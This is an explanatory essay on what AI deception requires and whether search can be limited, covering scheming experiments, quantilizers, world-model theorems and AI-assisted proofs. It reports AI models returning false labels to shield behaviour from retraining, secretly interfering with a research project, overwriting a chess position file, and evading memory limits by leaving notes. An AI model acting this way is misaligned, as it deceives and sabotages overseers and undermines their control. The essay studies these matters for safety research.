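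The same scenarios offer a rare test of search. In some versions, Ruan and colleagues added a hint about how to pursue the long-term goal. A detailed hint supplies a plan that the model might not have found by itself. Replacing a light hint with a detailed one raised the scheming rate from 71% to 98% for OpenAI's o1 and from 77% to 96% for o4-mini, but only from 63% to 69% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So the two OpenAI models may often have lacked a plan, while something else may have limited Claude's scheming. But a model may also take a hint to mean that scheming is allowed, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

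### A label with consequences

The clearest recent test of the objective comes from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail experiment. Language models judged transcripts in which another AI refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. They had to label the other AI as compliant or non-compliant, and the correct label was always "non-compliant" because it had refused.

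The researchers then varied what they told the judge about how the labels would be used. They told it either that transcripts labelled non-compliant would discourage similar behaviour in future models, or that transcripts labelled compliant would. The table gives the share of 90 calls in which the judge returned the false label.

| Judge | A true label discourages refusal | No stated consequence | A false label discourages the behaviour |
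|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | Not compared here | 3.3% |

The judges had only two labels to choose from, and the prompt included the consequences of each, so neither search nor prediction can explain much of the difference between versions. A judge whose only objective was an accurate label would have given the same answer in every version. These judges also weighed the effect on future models' behaviour, and some wrote in their reasoning that the true label would train away behaviour they considered right. Their objective extended far beyond the current task, which gave them a reason to return a false label.

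Many people would also sympathise with this objective, since the refusals concerned mass surveillance and experiments meant to distress AI systems. A system can deceive people for a good cause as well as a bad one, and either way it misleads anyone who relies on the label.

The rates depend heavily on the setup. Lynch and colleagues chose subjects that Claude models tend to care about, so the lower rates of other companies' models, between 1% and 14%, don't show that those models are more honest in general. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's rate of false labels to 6.7%, mostly because the model began refusing to give a label. Under the original definition, when given an official option to decline, Claude models usually took it but still returned false labels in 4% to 27% of calls.

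### Beliefs about being tested

A model that thinks it is being tested may lie more because nobody will be hurt, or less because somebody is watching. Experiments on deception can therefore overstate or understate how much a model would lie outside a test.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for a way to control what a model believes about its situation. They trained small models to treat statements in a special part of the prompt as facts they already knew, and tested this method on some of the 2025 scenarios from Lynch's team. In these initial experiments, the method didn't clearly work better than putting the same text in the ordinary instructions or editing the scenario. Sutradhar and Roger attribute this to small models often acting as if they believed the ordinary instructions anyway.

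Other evidence is similarly inconclusive. In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a research project it had objected to in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't, though it may have suspected a test in those runs too.

A model that is told its situation is real also may not believe it. The training that Sutradhar and Roger used worked fairly well for facts about the world. For facts about the model's own situation, they measured only behaviour, and a model that is playing along could behave the same way as one that believes the statement.

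## Can one part be strong while the others stay weak?

Deception usually depends on all three parts, so a useful system that lacks one, or has a weak one, would be less likely to deceive people. Many existing systems lack at least one. A weather forecasting program has a very accurate model of the atmosphere, but it has no objective and compares no plans. A ten-line program could have an objective as broad as making everyone happy forever, but compare only two plans, turning a thermostat up or turning it down.

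AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, is a more impressive example. It plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any human, and it searches tens of thousands of positions a second. Its world model contains the exact rules but nothing outside the game, and its objective doesn't extend past the end of the game.

AlphaZero doesn't even need a model of the people it beats. When it looks ahead, it assumes that its opponent plays about as well as it does. This is fairly safe when one player's gain is the other's loss, because a plan that does well against the best replies does at least as well against worse ones. Similarly, if the safety-report assistant assumed that its reviewer would catch every lie, it would never find one worth telling. To exploit the real reviewer, it has to know something about that person's weaknesses.

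So in small worlds, one of the three parts can be strong while the others stay weak. It is much less clear that this is possible in a system that runs a company or develops medicines.

### Models that leave things out

AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, learns a world model from experience instead of being given the rules of the game. Training only requires that model to predict rewards, the likely final result and which moves are promising, not to reproduce the board. MuZero still roughly matched AlphaZero's strength.

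In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave this idea a formal definition, called value equivalence. Choose a set of policies and a set of functions *v* that score states. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if, for every policy and every *v* in those sets, both give the same average for

> reward now + *g* × *v*(next state)

where *g* is the discount factor. The model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect these averages.

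For example, suppose a plan for the safety report has three possible results.

| Result | Real chance | Chance in a simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and the manager is content | 50% | 80% |
| Approved, but the manager is angry later | 30% | 0% |
| Rejected | 20% | 20% |

An assistant that scores only approval loses nothing by using the simplified model, since both columns give an 80% chance of approval. If its objective also subtracts 0.5 points for an angry manager, the real average is 0.65, but the simplified model still gives 0.80. A model that gets both averages right must have all three chances right. In general, the more policies and scoring functions a model must give the right averages for, the fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left.

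A narrow objective therefore allows a patchy world model, but the gaps don't necessarily make the assistant safe. Its model can leave out the manager's anger and the customers' injuries, because they don't affect the score, but it must still cover whether the reviewer will telephone a colleague to check a lie. The assistant then has the knowledge that helps it get approval, but may have none about the harm to everybody else.

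### What a general agent has to know

People mostly want AI systems that can do many different jobs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents good at a wide enough range of goals must have an internal model of the world. For these agents, the proof refutes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that such a model might not be needed because the world is its own best model.

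The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads to a next state with some fixed probability *P*. The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of the goal, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Earlier formulas used *n* differently, for the number of candidate plans. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it achieves each goal at least 90% as often as the best agent would.

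The proof works by giving the agent either-or choices and inferring probabilities from what it chooses. In a simplified example, a lever sometimes opens a door. We ask the agent to make the door open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times over the next 50 pulls, and its first action commits it to one of the two. A good agent picks "more" when *k* is small and "at most" when *k* is large. If it switches at about *k* = 35, we can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time, even if nobody trained the agent to predict this.

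For goals deeper than one step, Richens and colleagues show that an observer can recover every transition probability from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

> √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

| Probability *P* | Goal depth *n* | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
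| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

Making the goals a hundred times deeper makes the bound on the model's error ten times tighter. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. The last row shows the exception that matters most for safety. When an event happens 1% of the time, an error of 0.02 allows a model in which it never happens. An agent can therefore be very good at fairly deep goals without having learned about rare events, such as the one reviewer in a hundred who checks everything.

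A second theorem covers myopic agents, whose goals concern only the state immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices don't imply any bound on a transition probability. An agent choosing between two levers has to know which is more likely to open a door, but it makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 60% or 20% and 10%. A myopic agent can therefore succeed without a good world model, though it may still have one.

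Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

This rules out one combination, wide competence with a poor world model, but leaves many others possible. An agent that can achieve a wide range of goals on request can still have a narrow objective. A satellite navigation system needs a good model of the roads to find a route to any address, but each journey is a narrow objective. The theorem doesn't require much search at run time either, since the agent could have learned good responses during training. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the model can be recovered from the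 agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The theorem is also less informative about people than about levers, because it assumes that the agent observes everything, that the probabilities never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A reviewer's suspicions are hidden and change as the reviewer learns, and an assistant caught lying may be unable to regain the reviewer's trust. An agent probably needs to know more under these conditions, but nobody has proved how much more.

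Finally, the agent needs an accurate model only of the environment its goals are about. For example, a system that can reach any goal among proof steps must predict proof steps well, but the theorem doesn't imply that it knows what a reviewer is.

### Do hard tasks require dangerous plans?

There is another reason to doubt that the parts can stay separate in useful systems. Perhaps some tasks are so hard that anything able to do them needs strong search and a good world model, and will find dangerous plans when it uses them. The danger would then come from the task, and it would matter little which system did the searching. Put together from several writers, the argument goes roughly like this:

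1. Only a tiny fraction of the possible plans for a hard task would work.
2. Nobody can specify the steps in advance, so whatever does the task has to choose steps by their results and adapt when something goes wrong.
3. Most of the plans that would work involve gaining resources and power along the way.
4. Most ways of gaining power are bad for people.
5. A search for a plan that works will therefore probably return a dangerous one.

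Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett make the most detailed case for the first two premises in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training* (2024). They consider work on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Such work runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw, and memorising a response to every possible obstacle would take far too much computing. It takes less computing to keep the desired outcome in mind and work out a response to each obstacle as it comes up. The AI would also have to learn new facts and skills, and humans who directed this learning would slow it down to roughly human speed. Gillen and Barnett claim that the AI would be "approximately consequentialist", meaning that its behaviour would look like choosing actions to bring about an outcome, though they don't claim that it would pursue that outcome perfectly or by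 any means necessary.

The other premises come mainly from the AI researcher John Wentworth, as Raymond Arnold paraphrases him in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* Wentworth asks us to imagine a list of every plan that might cure cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. Most of the promising plans involve acquiring resources, because resources help with nearly everything. Human values are complicated, so only a small share of the plans respect them. Wentworth thinks people badly underestimate how many plans there are and how few of the promising ones are harmless when they imagine that an AI asked for 100 plans would give about 50 reasonable ones. Reading each plan before carrying it out might not help much, since the reader would have to recognise the harmful ones and might have to read a great many before finding a safe one.

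The first premise seems right, and the second is plausible for research on this scale. The third is true in a weak sense, because any serious cancer programme needs money, laboratories and staff. But a research grant is also a resource, and getting one doesn't usually hurt anybody. Most of the argument therefore depends on the fourth premise. It has the same weakness as counting reward functions, because no real system is equally likely to choose every possible plan.

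Suppose that for every harmless plan that works, there are 1,000 harmful ones. A system that draws from human research proposals will find harmless plans much more often than that. If drawing from proposals makes harmless plans 10,000 times as common relative to harmful ones, the system will find ten harmless plans for every harmful one. Training on human writing could plausibly have this kind of effect. It would help less with tasks that people have never come close to doing, because there are few examples to learn from, and a long search that rewards only success could move the system away from the human examples it started from. Wentworth's argument is therefore more convincing for very hard tasks than for merely laborious ones.

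Yudkowsky's replies to Ngo in 2021 suggest where the danger might begin. He didn't set them out as a scale, but they make one.

| Task | What it adds, according to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|
| Proving theorems that a machine can check | Might take only shallow patterns and a very deep search |
| Analysing data from a particle collider that the AI neither built nor ran | The AI models the real world, but has no influence on what it observes |
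| Active science | The AI searches for experiments that will have particular consequences |
| Solving AI alignment for people | The AI writes AI code and models human psychology in great detail |

The move to active science matters most because designing an experiment already involves choosing actions by their predicted results. In Yudkowsky's analogy, training a system to be very good at driving red cars also makes it nearly as good at driving blue ones. If planning experiments and planning around people have as much in common as driving red and blue cars, then a system that is good at the first is close to being good at the second.

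Ngo thought that causal reasoning came in degrees, and that an AI might learn only as much of it as its training rewarded. For instance, an AI trained on experiments that take hours or days might be excellent at them and still lose track of what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky pointed out that skills often extend beyond the range covered in training. For example, a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (word fragments) also worked on passages of about 4,000. Language models can now work for much longer than they could in 2021, but developers have trained them to do this, so the improvement doesn't show whether the ability would have spread without such training.

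In 2026 Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argued that a good world model does little by itself. His example was 100 AIs with the business ability of Jeff Bezos, who has earned about $250 billion. Together they might earn $25 trillion in 20 years, but only if they went out into the world, acted without a human approving each step and kept learning. A critic suggested separating the world model from the rest of the system, using it to simulate what the AI would do, and discarding the AI if the results were terrible. Byrnes replied that the model might have 10 million unlabelled parts and that the AI would consult and edit it several times a second, so human inspection would make the whole system hopelessly slow. His argument is a good reason to expect companies to combine the parts, since the combined system earns more, but it doesn't show that they have to.

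### From chess to taking over the galaxy

Ngo answered Wentworth's argument by changing the task. He proposed replacing "cure cancer" throughout with each of the following:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster;
- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's;
- solve the Riemann hypothesis;
- found a billion-dollar company;
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company;
- take over the USA;
- solve the alignment problem;
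- take over the galaxy.

The argument has the same structure for each task, but it is clearly wrong about chess, since existing chess programs haven't tried to gain power. Ngo thought it was very likely wrong about poetry and probably wrong about the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to accept it for the galaxy. So the danger of a task must depend on something other than the argument's structure, and Wentworth hadn't explained why curing cancer is more like the galaxy task than like chess.

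Some readers replied that a powerful enough AI is dangerous even at chess. It might drug the grandmaster, or gather computers to check its play for mistakes. One reader imagined an AI that can give any advice, and first recommends asking the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realises that the AI knows about an affair and deliberately loses.

The Madrid plan depends on all three parts. The AI needs candidate plans that include conversation, a world model that covers the grandmaster's private life, and an objective that keeps rising with the chance of winning. Without that objective, normal play would be good enough. AlphaZero has only the objective. The language models that overwrote a chess position to beat a strong engine had access to the computer running the game, so their candidate plans included more than chess moves.

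Ngo accepted that a powerful enough AI would do bad things when given almost any task, so he thought we could learn little about a task by considering such an AI. He wanted to know how agentic the first AI able to do each task would have to be. Evolution shaped humans for taking over territory much more than for mathematics, so an AI might be far better than us at mathematics and still be worse than us at gaining power.

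In the same discussion, another reader suggested that a task's safety depends on how easy it is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. Solving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system can probably do it. Founding a billion-dollar company is hard and closely tied to the real world, so it probably requires a dangerous system. A trading program might manage it alone, as someone pointed out, but a company that has to sell a real product against established competitors needs an AI that can outwit people.

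This improves on difficulty alone and fits the three parts fairly well, since a hard task needs more search and an entangled one needs a world model that covers people. But it gives no threshold for how much of either is too much. Ngo raised this problem when he asked why the danger should start at one level of difficulty and not at half or twice that level. Isolation also depends partly on the system and its permissions. AlphaZero and the models that edited the position file had the same task, winning at chess, but only those models had access to the file.

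### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

One of Ngo's hypothetical examples has since happened. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, after two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement and several separate checking programs had accepted it.

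Gillen and Barnett give proving Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of work on the scale that concerns them, so proving the Riemann hypothesis surely qualifies too. There is no sign that Claude gathered resources to prove it, as Bostrom's imagined AI did when it used up the solar system. This counts against the claim that every task of this difficulty leads to dangerous plans. It is also what we would expect if the suggestion about isolation is right, since talking to people or having money doesn't make a proof more valid.

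Mathematicians can trust the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before they understand it because a machine can check it. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), the unpublished version in ordinary mathematical language runs to about 60,000 pages. Volunteers ran the checks on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. A plan to cure cancer has no such checker. Its steps involve patients, companies and regulators, so people would have to judge a 60,000-page plan by reading it or trying it out.

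But the proof is a poor example of one strong part beside two weak ones, because Claude is a general language model that also writes software, answers emails and, to some extent, predicts people's reactions. It did the task without a dangerous plan, but a system limited to mathematics would have been better evidence that mathematical ability can exist without those other abilities.

Claude also had human help. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the result took months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. Alpöge gives Claude more of the credit. He says he had the idea of combining two approaches and guided Claude to a promising setting, but then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).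 A person therefore did at least some of the long-range planning, including deciding to attack this problem. If Ngo is right that agency and mathematical ability are different things, one way to keep them separate is for a human to supply much of the agency.

Yudkowsky reads the proof as a warning. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says that over three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis, more than any other result, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compares the news to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the product isn't deadly yet, but the same process may soon go further. He expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI.

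His 2026 warning is compatible with his 2021 view that theorem proving might be comparatively safe. In 2021 he was describing a shallow system trained only on mathematics, whereas the warning is about methods that could improve other abilities.

Alternatively, these abilities may not extend much beyond abstract subjects. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers both possibilities without choosing between them. AI may be close to the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Bostrom have warned about, or models may be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

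Josh Snider goes further in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (2026). He agrees that AI is advancing fast but thinks it was lucky that superhuman research came before broad autonomy in the real world, because an AI that can do such research might help solve alignment before anyone builds a more dangerous one. He adds that Claude could have given up, steered Alpöge to an easier problem or broken into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution, and apparently did none of these. One reader asked how research differs from real-world autonomy. The question is fair because Snider also describes Claude as trustworthy enough to leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks. Another reader thought that alignment might be far harder than the Riemann hypothesis, in which case an AI could be good enough to speed up AI research but not to make AI safe.

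Claude's incidents on real websites earlier in 2026 are another reason to doubt Snider's optimism. They show that a model can act on the world in ways nobody intended before it is especially good at practical planning, such as organizing a wedding. But the incidents involved ordinary web tasks and security exercises, so they don't support the idea that mathematical skill causes such behavior.

The evidence so far fits both readings of the proof. People have also been unreliable judges of which tasks are out of reach for AI. Mowshowitz reports that a week before the announcement, forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035. A safety plan that relies on knowing how hard a task is for AI could therefore fail with little warning.

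Yudkowsky's phrase about testing suggests sorting tasks by how easy they are to test, which differs from the approach Ngo's readers proposed. Training works best where a system can make many attempts and get a quick, reliable score. Proofs are easy to test and isolated from people. Running a company for five years is entangled with people, and it is slow and expensive to test. Advertising is harder to place, because it is just as entangled with people, but a company can measure its effect on millions of them within a day. If the methods behind the proof spread to other tasks that are easy to test, they may improve AI's ability to influence people long before they produce an AI that can run a company.

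## Can the search be limited without losing usefulness?

Search power looks like the easiest of the three to limit, because it can often be expressed as a number. An assistant that samples 16 plans for its safety report instead of 1,000 is much less likely to find a lie that its reviewer is certain to believe, but it is also less likely to find an ingenious repair. A limit reduces usefulness more on some tasks than on others, and its safety benefit depends on whether it also covers the search that happened during training.

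### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that looks for good actions without looking for the best one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this agent, called a quantilizer, as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. It works in four steps:

1. Start from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as everything a human might do, weighted by how likely a human is to do it.
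2. Rank the actions by the agent's own score, *U*(*M*(*a*)).
3. Keep the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the probability.
4. Draw one of them at random, in proportion to its original probability.

With *q* = 0.01, the agent picks at random from the top 1% of what a human might do, and with *q* = 1 it imitates the human.

The safety guarantee takes two lines. Write *D*(*a*) for the probability of an action in the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) for the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The actions that survive step 3 have a total probability of *q*, so they must become 1/*q* times as likely for their probabilities to add up to 1. No action gains more than that. If *h*(*a*) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

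> Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose a human in the assistant's job would do something seriously harmful in 1 task out of 100,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do so in at most 1 task out of 1,000. It reaches that rate only if every harmful action scores in the top 1%. If harm is unrelated to the score, the rate stays at 1 in 100,000.

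Nobody has to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that has one rotten apple in it.

Best-of-*n* has a similar guarantee. An action can win only if it is among the *n* draws, and the chance of that is at most *n* times *D*(*a*), so best-of-100 also multiplies expected harm by at most 100. Taylor proved that a quantilizer does as well as possible among rules with the same cap on harm, but its advantage over best-of-*n* can be small. If scores follow a normal curve, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean and best-of-100 averages 2.51. A firm limit on *n* gives most of the benefit, and developers already know how to build it. How to train a quantilizer is still an open problem, according to a comment on the research organisation Forethought's newsletter.

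### What the guarantee leaves out

The trusted distribution has to be very safe already. If a human does serious harm in 1 task out of 100, the guarantee for *q* = 0.01 allows harm every time. Low rates are also hard to establish. Being 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 examples with no harmful ones.

Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee assumes the score leaves out only harms or limited benefits. For example, engineers may sometimes cut corners but also do slow checks that prevent accidents. If the score counts only speed, the quantilizer favours their fastest work, which has the cut corners and few of the checks. Carey proves that if the uncounted benefits can be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

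Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with bad proxies. One proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised this reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned from the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores, and they beat the maximiser on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot task, and only at *q* = 0.01, and they did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. These experiments are small, but they suggest that avoiding the maximiser's mistakes is easier than improving on the human.

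Harms also add up over repeated choices. The table continues the example above, assuming that the choices are independent and that the quantilizer is as harmful as its guarantee allows.

| Number of choices | Chance of at least one serious harm, human | Same, quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |

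The problem is worse if the choices are steps of a single plan. An agent that draws each of ten steps from the top 1% can make a particular ten-step plan 100¹⁰ times as likely as a human would, which is too large a factor to be a useful limit. If the agent draws the whole plan at once, the factor stays at 100, but the agent can be selective only once.

Finally, the cap applies to good actions as well as bad ones. Suppose one human research plan in a million would cure a disease. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 finds such a plan at most once in 10,000 attempts. Setting *q* to one in a million could make success likely but would also allow a millionfold increase in harm. Quantilizers are therefore much better suited to tasks people already do fairly well, such as writing an honest report, than to tasks at which almost everyone fails.

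### Good enough plans and early stopping

Satisficing means accepting a plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. An agent that draws plans from a trusted distribution until one passes a threshold is a quantilizer, with *q* equal to the share of plans that pass. But an agent that may accept any passing plan lacks a quantilizer's guarantee. It could build a maximiser and hand over the task, since that plan would probably pass too. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would avoid this if such a plan is very unlikely under the trusted distribution.

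*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models by maximising one main score while requiring the others to reach set thresholds. The system still maximises the main score, and the paper leaves open whether the thresholds reduce over-optimisation.

Early stopping limits the search during training. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised proxies in small artificial environments and found that real performance rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Their explanation is geometric, and is like walking toward a tower when the real destination is a house slightly to its left. At first, every step also brings the walker closer to the house. Then the walker reaches a fence and follows it in whichever direction gets closer to the tower, which may be away from the house.

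The stopping rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the two directions. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below its greatest possible value multiplied by the sine of that angle. For an angle of 30 degrees, training stops when the gain falls below half its maximum. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If someone underestimates the angle, the rule may not help at all.

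Marklund and colleagues call their theorem about intermediate optimisation "Goldilocks' Law". The theorem doesn't give developers a method for finding the right amount of optimisation. The researchers acknowledge that limiting a system's capability also limits the value it can produce.

### Avoiding the unfamiliar

Some newer methods let a system search widely but penalise unfamiliar plans. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal representations of typical answers. An answer with a large prediction error is probably unusual, so the method lowers its score. On school maths, with 512 sampled answers per question, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. On a varied set of reasoning problems, picking the answer the reward model scored highest out of 512 got 1.7% right, and using the corrected score got 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and picking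 the most familiar answer got 22.1%. Limiting how strongly a system selects for reward can therefore make it more useful when the reward model is bad enough.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) applies a similar idea to an idealised agent that learns about its environment. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it treats a reward of −*L* as possible, where *L* is large. It learns from experience that familiar behaviour earns good rewards, but it can't rule out −*L* if it tries something new. If *L* = 1,000 and the agent usually earns 0.9, a new scheme that would otherwise earn 1 is worth trying only if the chance of getting −1,000 is below about 1 in 10,000. Whenever the agent's expected reward drops to −1 or lower, a trusted mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random to explore, though less and less often.

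Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that, while acting for itself, it won't be the first to cause any event that has a short enough description. This combination is attractive because the agent maximises its expected reward nearly all the time. But the proofs are about an agent that no computer can run exactly, and the agent could still cause harms that take a long description. It also needs safe mentors, much as a quantilizer needs a safe distribution.

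### The dial

In 2021, Yudkowsky expected that soon after AI reached roughly human level, someone could destroy the world by cranking up such a system. When Ngo asked what that would involve, Yudkowsky said it meant running the system with "larger bounds on the for loops" and on more processors. A for loop repeats a step a set number of times, so a larger bound lets the program examine more possibilities.

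One precaution he described was to limit some internal quantity, such as how much text the system can attend to at once, then raise the limit slowly and only as far as the task needs. He didn't think such precautions would make the problem safe. A limit on memory fails, for instance, if the system can still see anything that carries information from earlier. An assistant that forgets everything after an hour could leave itself notes in the company's files. Ngo suggested training systems only on tasks where a long attention span brings no benefit, so they never develop one.

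Yudkowsky also doubted that a system limited in this way could do anything important enough. If a rock could save the world, he said, he could build a very safe rock. He had in mind actions that would stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, a far higher standard than most users have. A company that wants a decent safety report may need only a low setting.

### Search that training has already done

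Limiting search at run time doesn't affect amortised search. Suppose training makes a network's first answer as good as the best of a million answers from the original network. Sampling only one answer at run time (*n* = 1) doesn't undo this, and it wouldn't stop the model that learned to lie to travellers about their bookings. A quantilizer that uses such a model as its trusted distribution starts from the model's rate of lying and may multiply it.

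Chess gives the clearest measurements. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to score the possible moves in positions from 10 million games, which gave about 15 billion examples. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict these scores, then had it play the legal move it rated highest, without searching through possible replies. In fast games against humans on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster strength. It was weaker than Stockfish and did much worse against other programs than against humans. Training had therefore stored enough of what search can find to beat nearly all human players, but not all of it.

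A network may also look ahead internally, and a limit on the number of moves that the surrounding program explores wouldn't cover this. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's network when it picks a move in a single pass. In positions with one clearly best line of play, the researchers could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the activity on that future move's square also disrupted the network's choice unusually strongly. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

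Training and run-time search can partly replace each other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much run-time compute. At that rate, if a rule cut run-time search by a factor of 225, a developer could restore the lost strength with 100 times as much training. The rate may be quite different for language models that do office work, but limiting only one gives developers a reason to use more of the other.

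Run-time limits still have some value, because stored search works best in situations like those in training. The assistant can't have learned in training that this reviewer's colleague will be on a flight on Thursday afternoon, so it has to work out at run time what to do with that fact. But a general habit of reporting success after a failure works on many people without further search. A run-time limit should therefore protect better against schemes tailored to one person than against common tricks. To reduce the common tricks, developers have to limit or change the training, for example by stopping it earlier or penalising the model for moving far from its starting point.

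### Large searches with exact checkers

For some tasks, a tight limit on search would probably make an AI system much less useful. In September 2026 OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. After 88 hours they had a proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds, which settled one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents sent each other almost 5 million messages, and the computing cost several million dollars. The run took about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of work for one agent. Nearly 100 agents had needed about 50 hours for a related problem about fluids without friction.

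A month earlier, an Anthropic employee who wasn't a mathematician started a smaller search by asking Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. The employee told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and thousands of numerical checks. This attempt didn't prove the hypothesis, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had known that at least 41.6% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where they would all lie if the hypothesis were true, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%.

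Both cases resemble Yudkowsky's tactic of increasing search power gradually, though nobody seems to have done it for safety. They also show that stopping too soon can make a search useless, since a limit of 650 ideas would have produced nothing. But both searches drew on earlier work. OpenAI's agents built on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years, and Claude combined earlier papers. A good starting point can replace much of the search, as a good trusted distribution does for a quantilizer.

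In both cases the result also went through Lean, which a false proof can't pass however many candidates the system tries. But a slightly unreliable checker can accept far more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose one candidate in 100 million is right, and the checker wrongly accepts one in a million of the rest. Then about 100 wrong answers pass for every right one, and searching longer doesn't improve the ratio. Most software tests are unreliable in this sense, because a program can pass them all and still be faulty.

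Even an exact checker verifies only the statement it receives, and Quanta Magazine notes that people still have to confirm that this formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The checker also doesn't check how the agents found the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge on closely related problems, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied using their prompts or proofs. Lean can't settle such a dispute, because a proof is equally valid whether the agents discovered its main idea, read it in a paper or stole it. Claude's copies had a command line and downloaded 54 papers, so their candidate plans included much more than steps in a proof.

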